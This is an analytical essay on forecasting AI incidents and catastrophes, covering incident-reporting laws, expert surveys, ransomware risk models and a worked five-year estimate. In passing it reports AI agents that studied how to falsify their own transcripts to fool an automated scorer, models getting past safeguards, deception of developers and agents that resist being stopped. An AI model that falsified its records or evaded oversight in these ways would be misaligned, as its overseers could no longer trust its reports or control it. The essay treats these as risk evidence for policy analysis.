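| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model, or from loss of control of it; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to get round controls | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Only in the deception category |
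| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, in categories close to California's | 72 hours | Much as in California |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | 2 to 15 days | No, because the harm must have occurred |

California's deception category applies only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and it excludes tests designed to elicit deception. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so whether it was reportable in California depends on whether it fits this category. The agents studied how to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7 per cent of those it evaluated, which supports reporting. However, the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, which may not count as subverting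 the developer's controls. The Gemini incidents probably fall outside the law, since on Google's account they involved neither injury nor deception.

New York's legislature passed a broader definition in 2025. It covered a model acting on its own, without a user's request, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face attack would have fitted that definition much more easily. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

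The EU's deadlines are better suited to compiling records than to handling emergencies. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that responders may need information within hours or minutes in an emergency. It is also less clear how the EU's rules apply to a model that a company uses only internally, such as the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

From 2027, California must publish anonymised summaries of the reports it receives. These will give a count of serious incidents that depends less on press interest. The observatory wants companies to monitor and disclose serious loss-of-control incidents, which would add near misses to the record. Calculating incident rates would also require developers to disclose how many runs their agents made, which none of the three laws makes them do.

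### Forecasting the next count

Forecasts of incident counts are mostly informal. In September, Mills's sources said that the number of episodes under investigation could grow well beyond tens of thousands, while some people at OpenAI thought later disclosures would probably be less severe than the Hugging Face attack. Neither statement has a deadline or an exact definition, and the first states only a possibility, so nobody could score them.

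Simple extrapolation from the observatory's figures can give poor forecasts. In March 2026, a forecaster who expected the previous four months' 4.9-fold growth to repeat would have predicted about 2,000 cases for July, more than six times the actual number. Extrapolating the rise between June and July gives an even less plausible figure of more than 8,000 cases in December.

The monthly average is a safer starting point for a forecast. The observatory had recorded 1,664 cases in 2026 when it published the July figure. If that total ran to the end of July, the average was about 238 a month. If incidents were independent and arrived at a steady rate, monthly counts would usually fall within about 30 of that average, but June was 80 below it and July 68 above. Incidents or reports evidently come in bursts, so a forecast for one month needs a range several times wider than a steady rate would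 imply.

The wording of a forecasting question matters as much for AI incidents as it does for nuclear war. "How many AI incidents will occur in 2026?" can't be settled on 31 December, because the AI Incident Database's editors will keep adding that year's cases for years afterwards. Forecasters could instead ask how many incident numbers the database will contain on 31 December, which they can check that day, but the answer depends partly on how much time the editors have.

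The observatory's incident counts fall from 516 at a score of 5 to 152 at 6, 29 at 7 and one at 8. Extending this curve would not forecast a larger disaster, because the scores mix the seriousness of the behaviour with the strength of the evidence for it. A trivial deception with a complete transcript can outscore a poorly documented destructive act. Clauset and Woodard extended a similar curve for terrorist attacks, but they used deaths, which measure the size of an attack.

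## Expert forecasts and risk models for AI catastrophes

Nobody can extrapolate from the AI incidents on record to a disaster that kills thousands or millions of people, so some researchers have asked experts to forecast such disasters directly. Others have broken one kind of attack into steps and estimated each step.

### A serious disaster by 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey, run from 19 May to 10 June 2026, of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In one question, respondents estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert's estimate was 62 per cent, the median superforecaster's was 70 per cent and the public's was 35 per cent.

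Assuming such an event happens at all, both experts and superforecasters gave a 25 per cent chance that it would happen by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance that it would happen by 2035. Multiplying the 25 per cent by each group's median chance that the event ever happens gives an overall chance by 2031 of about 15 per cent for the experts and 17 per cent for the superforecasters. For the experts, these dates imply a fairly steady chance of 3 to 5 per cent a year.

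The death threshold is low enough that one airliner crash could meet it. Forecasters most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and next most often from military systems.

The surveyed experts also forecast the chance of a global catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10 per cent of the world's people within five years. Their median forecasts depended heavily on how fast AI advances by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

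| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 it is more than twelvefold. Even the 5 per cent forecast for a global catastrophe by 2050 is only about a twelfth of the 62 per cent forecast for a smaller disaster, so the experts evidently expect most serious AI disasters to stop far short of a global catastrophe. Some forecasters thought that early disasters would lead governments to adopt protective rules before one could happen.

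An overall forecast of catastrophe would also need the probability of each scenario. The panel was first asked what percentage of panellists would later choose each scenario as the closest to reality, but the institute reported the answers as the scenarios' probabilities. A panellist who was certain of slow progress but expected only 60 per cent of colleagues to agree should have answered 60 per cent for that scenario. The institute revised its report after readers objected, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

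### Catastrophe in 18 areas out of 24

A second survey produced much more alarming figures. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 areas of AI risk. They used a Delphi study, in which participants answer in rounds, see one another's anonymous reasons and may revise their answers. The rounds ran from September to November 2025, and the forecasts covered the next five years.

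For each area, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or an intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy. Assuming that organisations and governments took no further measures against AI risks, the experts gave catastrophic harm an average probability of at least 10 per cent in 18 of the 24 areas. The table shows four of these 18, with the averages if organisations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts.

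| Area | No further measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The last column is hard to interpret, because the researchers deliberately left the measures vague and the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

### Why the two surveys disagree

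The most dangerous area has a 21.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe by late 2030, so the chance of a catastrophe in at least one area can't be lower than that. This is above the 15 to 17 per cent that the institute's survey implies by 2031, even though the Delphi threshold for deaths is 20,000 times as high. If the 18 areas were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent. Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of inference, because they did not ask about the areas jointly and the catastrophes are probably correlated.

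Correlation between the areas can't easily explain the gap, however. The expected number of areas with a catastrophe is the sum of their individual chances, whether or not the catastrophes are correlated, so 18 areas at 10 per cent each give an average of 1.8. If the chance of any catastrophe was only 15 per cent, then whenever one happened, an average of 12 of the 18 areas would have to have one. That is a lot to assume, even though the list has some overlap built in. A bioweapon designed with AI would count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and perhaps also under competitive dynamics and governance failure, which are more causes of harm than kinds of harm.

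The wording explains more. Both surveys set a financial threshold of $100 billion, but the institute asked about an event, while the Delphi scale also covers losses that build up gradually. The Delphi scale does not require an event, although Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes its threshold as "an event". One panellist, quoted in PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, complained that AI had already caused substantial harm on this scale if just 200 graphic designers earning $50,000 had each lost a year's work. By the same arithmetic, the loss of a year's work by two million such workers would count as a catastrophe, even if the economy as a whole gained.

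Cybercrime losses can build up in the same way. In the institute's survey, the median expert expected the FBI to receive reports of $25 billion in losses in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028, even with slow AI progress. At that pace, cumulative losses would pass $100 billion by 2029 without any single attack coming near that size, though AI would cause only part of them.

The choice of experts probably matters too. Some of the Delphi panellists nominated themselves, and each rated only the areas they claimed to know, so each area had between 34 and 163 raters. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such panellists may be unusually worried. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel covers a wider field, including AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers, according to its report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

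In the institute's survey, superforecasters gave a higher probability of a serious disaster than experts did, so the gap can't be explained simply by experts being more alarmed. Past results don't clearly favour either group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well overall on 38 questions from 2022 that had resolved by mid-2025.

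The answer format may have raised the Delphi figures further. A panellist with no idea how bad the harm would be might spread the 100 points evenly, which puts 20 per cent on catastrophe, close to the highest averages in the study. The study also reports means, while the institute reports medians. If 80 experts say 2 per cent and 20 say 50 per cent, the median is 2 per cent but the mean is 11.6, enough to put the area above the 10 per cent line. A minority of high answers could well have raised the study's means in this way, because the panellists disagreed most about the chance of catastrophic harm.

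Saeri and colleagues say that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but that range is wide enough to include both 1 per cent and 10 per cent. For the chance of a single large disaster, the institute's estimate of 15 to 17 per cent is the better starting point, because people could later agree on whether the event had happened. The Delphi study is more useful for comparing areas, though its five highest average severity scores all fall between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. Both surveys closed before the attack on Hugging Face, so neither reflects it.

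### Modelling a ransomware attack

Risk modellers have to describe how a disaster would happen, while a forecaster can give a probability, such as 15 per cent, without doing so. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) object that published risk estimates for AI mostly measure only what a model can do. A capability score is only an input to a risk estimate, which must also cover who would use the capability, against whom, and with what result.

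*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes a six-step method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), by much of the same team, applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack and gives the most detail on ransomware attacks against small businesses.

1. **Choose a scenario.** The modellers combine a type of attacker, a target and a method. Here a criminal group of middling skill breaks into a small firm through a flaw in its public-facing software, locks its data and demands payment.
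2. **Build the model.** Yearly damage is the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes in a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage per success. The chance of success is itself a chain of steps, such as getting in and running malicious code, and every step must work.
3. **Estimate the risk without AI.** The modellers use crime statistics, case studies and a specialist's review. To test the review process, they once secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer, who objected to all three.
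4. **Pick indicators of AI capability.** They use two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, and rank the tasks by difficulty.
5. **Estimate the effect of AI.** Nine security experts estimate each factor on the assumption that attackers have an AI system that can solve every task up to a given difficulty. With ten factors and five difficulty levels, that makes 50 estimates each, all with a range and a stated confidence. The experts then discuss their answers and revise them.
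6. **Combine the estimates.** A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and calculates the yearly damage. Thousands of repetitions give a distribution of possible damage.

An example with invented numbers shows why the factors need separate estimates. Suppose 20 groups each make 50 attempts a year, 12 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The yearly damage is $24 million. If AI raises the number of groups to 25, the attempts per group to 80, the success rate to 18 per cent and the cost per success to $250,000, the damage rises to $90 million. The total nearly quadruples even though no factor grows by more than 60 per cent.

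In seven of the nine models, the risk was higher with the best AI systems of October 2025 than without AI. Only the ransomware model had a full panel of human experts. For the other eight, the modellers relied on five experts simulated by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For ransomware, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The increase in total risk based on the human experts' estimates could be more than ten times as large as the increase based on the simulated ones, so the other eight results may be much too low.

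The human answers also had problems. One expert, who had apparently overlooked the baseline, gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure for attackers without it. A few very high estimates pulled the average total above the middle half of the results. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

### What such models leave out

Some of the method's weaknesses apply even to familiar crimes. The estimates describe uncertainty about an average year, so they probably understate the risk where a few enormous attacks cause most of the damage. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling those attacks separately. The model also omits links between factors, though more criminals will presumably try an attack that often succeeds. Suppose there are equal chances of 100 attempts with a 5 per cent success rate and 300 attempts with a 15 per cent success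 rate. Multiplying the average number of attempts by the average success rate gives 20 successes, but the true average is 25.

Disasters without precedent are harder to model. The modellers favoured scenarios with a record of past attacks, and they concede that this leaves out new combinations, such as an AI agent attacking a new kind of target by a new method. The Hugging Face attack was such a combination. No human attacker chose the target, so the first factor in the ransomware model, the number of criminal groups, has no equivalent. Modellers also have no baseline without AI to start from when the risk is a loss of control over AI.

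In 2025, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues proposed filling this gap with a method they call dark speculation. One group imagines catastrophes and describes them in detail, including what causes each one and what might stop it. A separate group of insurance underwriters then prices each scenario by estimating how often it would happen and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers combine the results, and the process can start again with new scenarios. Before July 2026, for instance, the first group might have described an attack like the one on Hugging Face, and the underwriters would have had to set a rate for it without any past claims to go by.

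Keeping the two groups apart is sensible, because each added detail can make a vivid story seem more likely while actually making it less likely. As with Baum and colleagues' 14 routes to nuclear war, though, the underwriters need to check that their separate prices don't add up to a higher total risk than the historical record supports. Their prices will still be guesses, but the list of scenarios will be longer than one drawn from past cases.

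An advantage of numerical predictions, even doubtful ones, is that they can be checked against events. If a model predicts that AI will multiply ransomware damage by ten and the losses hardly change, something in the model is wrong. A prediction that AI will raise the risk "significantly" is harder to test because it is consistent with almost any outcome.

### Belief and plausibility

When underwriters price an unprecedented scenario, or panellists spread their points evenly across the possible outcomes, they may be expressing ignorance as a probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes separating ignorance from probability. "P(doom)" is popular shorthand for the probability that AI destroys humanity.

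Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. In Lohn's technical sense, belief is the evidence in favour of an outcome. You can be sure of only one star, so your belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6. Plausibility is whatever the evidence has not ruled out. Two sides definitely have no star, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6. If asked for a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

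An expert's view can be written as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that the catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1. Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N). For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

Different triplets can give the same probability. Both [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] give 25 per cent, but an expert who gives the first claims to know everything relevant, while one who gives the second claims to know almost nothing. Experts can also give different probabilities while agreeing on part of the evidence. In one study that Lohn cites, a group worried about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25 per cent, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1 per cent. The worried group could hold [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and the sceptics [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5].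 They would then agree on the evidence for catastrophe and differ only on the evidence against it. Lohn doubts that this was the case, since the two groups also gave different reasons for their forecasts, but nobody asked them the questions needed to find out.

Combining expert forecasts is difficult because the result depends on how the analyst interprets the belief that each expert doesn't assign to catastrophe. Suppose two independent experts are 15 and 20 per cent confident of a catastrophe. If their remaining belief represents ignorance, the combined belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32 per cent, because catastrophe lacks support only if both experts' evidence fails. If their remaining belief is that no catastrophe will happen, they agree on catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on safety with weight 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, and they contradict each other with the remaining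 0.29. Yager's rule treats this contradiction as ignorance, while Dempster's rule discards it and scales up the other weights to sum to 1.

| What the experts' remaining doubt means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

The same two opinions can therefore give a belief anywhere from 3 to 32 per cent. Asking the experts what their doubt means would narrow this range, but the analyst would still have to choose a rule. Lohn acknowledges that this is an important shortcoming.

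There is a good case for keeping probabilities as well. From belief and plausibility alone, an insurer who must pay $100 if the die shows a star can work out only that a fair premium lies between $17 and $67. To set a price, the insurer has to choose a figure in that range, and that figure works as a probability. A government deciding whether to restrict an AI system faces the same problem. Plausibility is also a poor guide to priorities, because it is close to 100 per cent for any disaster, however far-fetched, that nobody has found evidence against.

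Probability can represent ignorance too. A Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior on the share of sides with stars can apply Laplace's rule to the three visible sides, which gives each hidden side a 40 per cent chance of having a star. The chance of rolling a star is then 37 per cent. The Bayesian can convey how much they don't know by adding that seeing the hidden sides would change this to 17, 33, 50 or 67 per cent. Lohn replies that such a prior imposes a structure that the evidence rarely justifies. That is true, but the rules for combining triplets impose a structure too, and people have had far more practice at making and scoring probability forecasts. Murray and colleagues considered methods like Lohn's for their risk models but chose probabilities, partly because the alternatives can require a lot of computation.

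In practice the disagreement is small, because Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities. He also wants them to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong it is that it won't. If the Delphi study had included these questions, its readers could tell whether a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe came from evidence of danger or from an even spread of points.

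## A worked estimate for a first-of-kind AI incident

An analyst with several weak kinds of evidence about one event has to combine them somehow. In 2019 Luisa Rodriguez did this for Rethink Priorities by averaging three estimates of the annual chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia:

- 0.9 per cent, Barrett and colleagues' median for a war that starts with a false alarm.
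- 0.24 per cent, from a 2015 survey of 50 national security experts, whose median was about 4.7 per cent over 20 years.
- 0.01 per cent, from superforecasters at the company Good Judgment. In 2018 they gave a 1 per cent chance that a state would kill someone in a nuclear attack before 2021, and a 3 per cent chance that such an attack, if it came, would kill someone in Russia.

Rodriguez weighted the three figures equally, which gives an average of 0.38 per cent. The false-alarm figure stood in for the risk of war from any cause, because Rodriguez expected accidents to account for most of that risk. Rodriguez also assumed that an attack on Russia would probably be part of an exchange with the United States, and wrote that formal Bayesian updating would have been better but there was no time for it.

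Readers objected to the equal weights, the mixture of time horizons and the arithmetic mean. One said they trusted the superforecasters most, whose figure barely affects the average. Another, a superforecaster bound by a confidentiality agreement, thought the Good Judgment numbers looked wrong. Rodriguez corrected one of them from 2 to 1 per cent, which lowered the average only from 0.39 to 0.38 per cent. With a geometric mean, the same correction would have lowered the result by a fifth. The false-alarm figure accounts for 78 per cent of the total, and if Rodriguez had used Barrett and colleagues' mean of 2 per cent instead of their median, the average would have been 0.75 per cent.

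The same steps can give an estimate of the chance that an AI-driven incident will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage in the five years from December 2026.

### Whether it has already happened

The main candidate is an American missile strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths in war, counted at least 157 dead, most of them children. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the Pentagon relied on the AI-powered Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets in that campaign.

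The evidence so far points to human error. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried reports that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States at fault, possibly because of outdated targeting data. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials who said that the compound had probably been on a target list that people compiled over decades, and that analysts had missed the school. But the Pentagon had released no findings by July, according to *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

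Amnesty International USA quotes Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic makes one of the models Maven uses, as saying that "a human made that final call, not Claude". That does not settle the cause, because a person can approve a target that an AI system suggested. The same difficulty arises in any war where an army uses AI to help choose targets.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about this kind of event, but its summary of the results does not define "AI-driven". The estimate below uses four rules:

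1. The harm must come from one event. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, a scale for rating AI incidents, likewise leaves out harm that builds up over many events.
2. The AI system must have made the difference, so that the harm would probably have stayed below the threshold without it.
3. Falls in share prices don't count as damage. Otherwise the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took hundreds of billions of dollars off technology shares in January 2025, might qualify.
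4. Deaths of combatants in a war don't count.

On present evidence Minab fails the second rule, so the number of past events is zero.

### Four years without one

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is a natural starting date, which gives about four years without such an incident. The rule of three then puts the upper bound on the rate at 0.75 events a year, which would mean a 98 per cent chance of at least one in the next five years. The Jeffreys prior gives a 33 per cent chance over the same period, but this comes almost entirely from the prior.

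Even this weak result depends on measuring exposure in years and on counting no events so far. If exposure instead means the amount of AI use, and use doubles every year, the next five years would contain 33 times as much exposure as the last four, and the Jeffreys figure would rise to 83 per cent. If exposure is still measured in years but an inquiry found that AI caused the Minab strike, the record would contain one event in four years, and the figure would be 70 per cent.

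### Serious incidents that stopped short

The near-miss route multiplies the number of serious incidents a year by the chance that any one of them becomes this large. Both numbers must refer to the same kind of incident. The tens of thousands of episodes that Mills reported would be the wrong count, since many were failed attempts or tests. Multiplying 20,000 episodes a year by a one in 1,000 chance of disaster would give 20 disasters a year.

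Here, a serious incident is one in which an AI system, or an attack that depends on AI, does real harm to outsiders and could plausibly have spread. The attack on Hugging Face and the breach of an Australian government website by OpenAI's agents both qualify. Every value in the table is an assumption.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents a year, averaged over five years | 5 | 20 | 60 |
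| Chance that one becomes this large | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Disasters a year | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| Chance of at least one in five years | 0.5% | 9.5% | 78% |

The high count of 60 is roughly what we would get from ten serious incidents in the first year, with the number doubling each year. The extreme columns are less likely than they look, because both assumptions have to be wrong in the same direction.

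Little evidence exists for estimating the chance that an incident grows. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the Hugging Face attack the most severe the company had seen, but it fell far short of the threshold. Security researchers told Mills that simple fixes would prevent some of what made the attack look so dangerous. Other researchers and executives had limited confidence in prevention, because models get past safeguards with techniques that may never have occurred to a human. If they are right, past incidents are a poor guide to how far the next one could spread.

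Underwriters could supply better guesses by pricing hypothetical AI disasters. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) calls for the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

### Two ways to combine the evidence

The institute's survey implies a chance of about 3 to 4 per cent a year, depending on whether "by 2031" means the start or the end of that year. At 3.5 per cent, the five-year chance is 16 per cent. The simplest method is to average this with the near-miss figure, giving each equal weight.

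| Near-miss figure used | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0.5%) | 8% | 3% |
| Middle (9.5%) | 13% | 13% |
| High (78%) | 47% | 45% |

The average deliberately excludes the record of four clean years. That record contains almost no information, yet adding its Jeffreys estimate of 33 per cent as a third, equally weighted source would raise the arithmetic mean from 13 to 20 per cent.

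The other method starts from the survey's estimate and updates it on events since the survey closed in June 2026. The main new evidence is the attack on Hugging Face. Suppose such an attack was 1.5 times as likely in a world where a disaster will happen within five years as in one where it won't. The odds then rise by half, and the chance of disaster goes from 16 to 23 per cent. If the attack was twice as likely, the chance becomes 28 per cent. The factor should probably be modest, because the panel had already named cyberattacks as one of the most likely causes.

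Averaging gives 13 per cent and updating gives 23 to 28 per cent. A reasonable central estimate is about one in six, with a range from 3 to 47 per cent. This is almost exactly what the survey implied, and the rest of the calculation mostly shows how little other evidence there is to weigh against the survey.

Some well-informed people would put the chance above this range. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, put the chance that AI misalignment will leave his listeners dead, enslaved or unable to live normally within a year at "maybe 20 percent" (Wilkins, 2026, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*). Such a disaster would far exceed the threshold used here. A 20 per cent annual chance comes to 67 per cent over five years. Including that figure as a third, equally weighted estimate would raise the arithmetic mean from 13 to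 31 per cent. One person's spoken figure should count for less than a panel's median, but Christiano's view is a reason not to treat 47 per cent as the upper limit.

### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and recalculates the arithmetic mean, which is 13 per cent at the middle values.

| Input | Values tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a serious incident becomes this large | 0.02% to 0.5% | 9% to 28% |
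| Serious incidents a year | 5 to 60 | 9% to 21% |
| Survey's annual chance | 1.75% to 7% | 9% to 20% |

Of the inputs, the chance that an incident grows affects the result most and has the least evidence behind it. Murray and colleagues recommend using risk models to find the largest uncertainties and direct new tests at them. The definition of the event matters more than anything in the table, because with a looser rule about cause, Minab would count and the event would no longer be first-of-kind.

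### Sources that share evidence

A second forecast adds less information than it seems to when both forecasters relied on the same facts. Suppose an analyst and two experts all start at 5 per cent, and each expert then moves to 16 per cent, which multiplies the odds by about 3.6. If the experts relied on separate evidence, the analyst should apply that factor twice and arrive at 41 per cent. If they relied on the same report, the analyst should apply it once and arrive at 16 per cent.

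Averaging avoids this error, but the average can still look more precise than it is. If n forecasts have equally large errors and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.8, four forecasts are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and a hundred to less than 1.25.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces AIRO, a dashboard that reports the median forecast of four AI models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. In September the models gave a 6 per cent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, compared with 2 per cent from the institute's experts. The models evidently didn't just copy the experts, but they may have read the experts' figures, because each one searches the web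 and reads sources before answering (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). They have certainly had access to the same news. Models with similar training data may also make similar mistakes.

The inputs to the worked estimate overlap too. The panelists knew that no such disaster had happened, which is another reason to leave out the four clean years. The Hugging Face attack influenced the assumed number of serious incidents and was also used to update the survey, so the near-miss figure and the updated survey figure should not be averaged.

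When forecasters publish their reasons, readers can see where their estimates depend on the same judgments. In forecasts of very deadly wars from Samotsvety (2024), one forecaster allowed 15 per cent for a conflict over Taiwan and another allowed 20 per cent. If both have misjudged Taiwan, both estimates are wrong, and a reader who saw only the final numbers could not tell that the errors had a common source.

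### What would change the estimate

Analysts should decide in advance what would change their minds, because almost any revision seems justified after a frightening event. The table covers the period to the end of 2027.

| Observation | Input it changes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-driven incident kills 10 to 49 people | Chance that an incident grows | Up |
| Agents outside a test keep working after their operators try to stop them | Chance that an incident grows | Up |
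| An inquiry finds that AI caused the Minab strike | Past events, from none to one | Up |
| No AI-driven incident kills ten people | Chance that an incident grows | Down |
| Serious incidents become rarer while companies' published run counts rise | Serious incidents a year | Down |

A rise in public reports of minor incidents is not in the table, because changes in attention or reporting rules can cause one.

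Counting smaller disasters is much more informative than waiting for a large one. If deaths in AI incidents followed the same curve as deaths in terrorist attacks, incidents with at least ten deaths would be about 9.5 times as common as those with at least 50. At the high rate of 0.3 large disasters a year, we would expect almost three incidents with at least ten deaths each year. The chance of a year with none would be only 6 per cent, compared with 83 per cent at the middle rate, so one such year would favour the middle rate over the high one by about 14 to 1. The terrorism curve may not fit AI, and this test would miss disasters that cause financial losses rather than deaths.

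An analyst can also adjust the estimate for AI progress. The AIRO models forecast that the best system would score 176 on an index of AI capabilities in March 2027. When each model was conditioned on a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose, typically by a factor of 1.42. That catastrophe is far larger than the event estimated here, so the factor is only a rough guide.

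*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* offers nine falsifiable predictions about how a first major cyber, biological or chemical attack may happen. Making such predictions is good discipline for a risk model, but analysts can test most of them only after an attack, so they help little in deciding whether to lower the estimate before then.

### Choosing without a precise number

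Some choices don't depend on where the annual rate falls within the range. In the near-miss calculation, as in the Carnegie measure when crises cannot skip a step, cutting either factor by a given percentage cuts the rate by the same percentage. Suppose a quarter of all serious incidents begin in tests, and better isolation of tests would halve that number. Better isolation would then lower the rate by an eighth. If automatic cut-offs would make every serious incident a third less likely to grow, they would lower the rate by a third. The cut-offs are the better choice whether the rate is 0.001 or 0.3 a year, provided that they don't encourage developers to run riskier tests.

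*How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) favours measures of this second kind. It describes a guide that advises governments to reduce vulnerabilities, limit how far harm spreads and keep the capacity to adapt, since nobody can reliably predict the probability, timing or severity of many AI risks. A hospital that can work without its computers is safer whether an AI agent, a criminal or a faulty update takes them down. But a government can't protect everything, so it still needs a rough idea of which failures are most likely.

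Whether to pay for a measure at all depends, like the choice about long-range weapons for Ukraine, on which side of a threshold the risk falls. A measure is worth its cost if

chance of the disaster × share of that chance removed × harm > cost

The harm must be estimated carefully because this event covers very different disasters. AIRO treats 100,000 deaths as equivalent to $220 billion of damage. At that rate, the event's threshold of 50 deaths equals $110 million, about 1/900 of its other threshold. This estimate assumes that the average harm is $20 billion and that each measure would reduce the event's probability by a fifth.

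| Cost over five years | Worthwhile if the chance is above | Decision if the chance is 3% to 47% |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2.5% | Adopt |
| $600 million | 15% | Depends on the estimate |
| $3 billion | 75% | Reject |

Only the $600 million measure needs a better estimate. An agency considering it could begin by searching the AI Incident Database for AI-driven incidents that killed at least ten people. The MIT AI Risk Initiative already rates the database's entries by severity, using a language model that agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other. The database has gaps, but the press would probably have reported an incident with ten deaths. The search would cost very little, and if it found no such incidents in the past four years, the high values in the near-miss table would be hard to defend.
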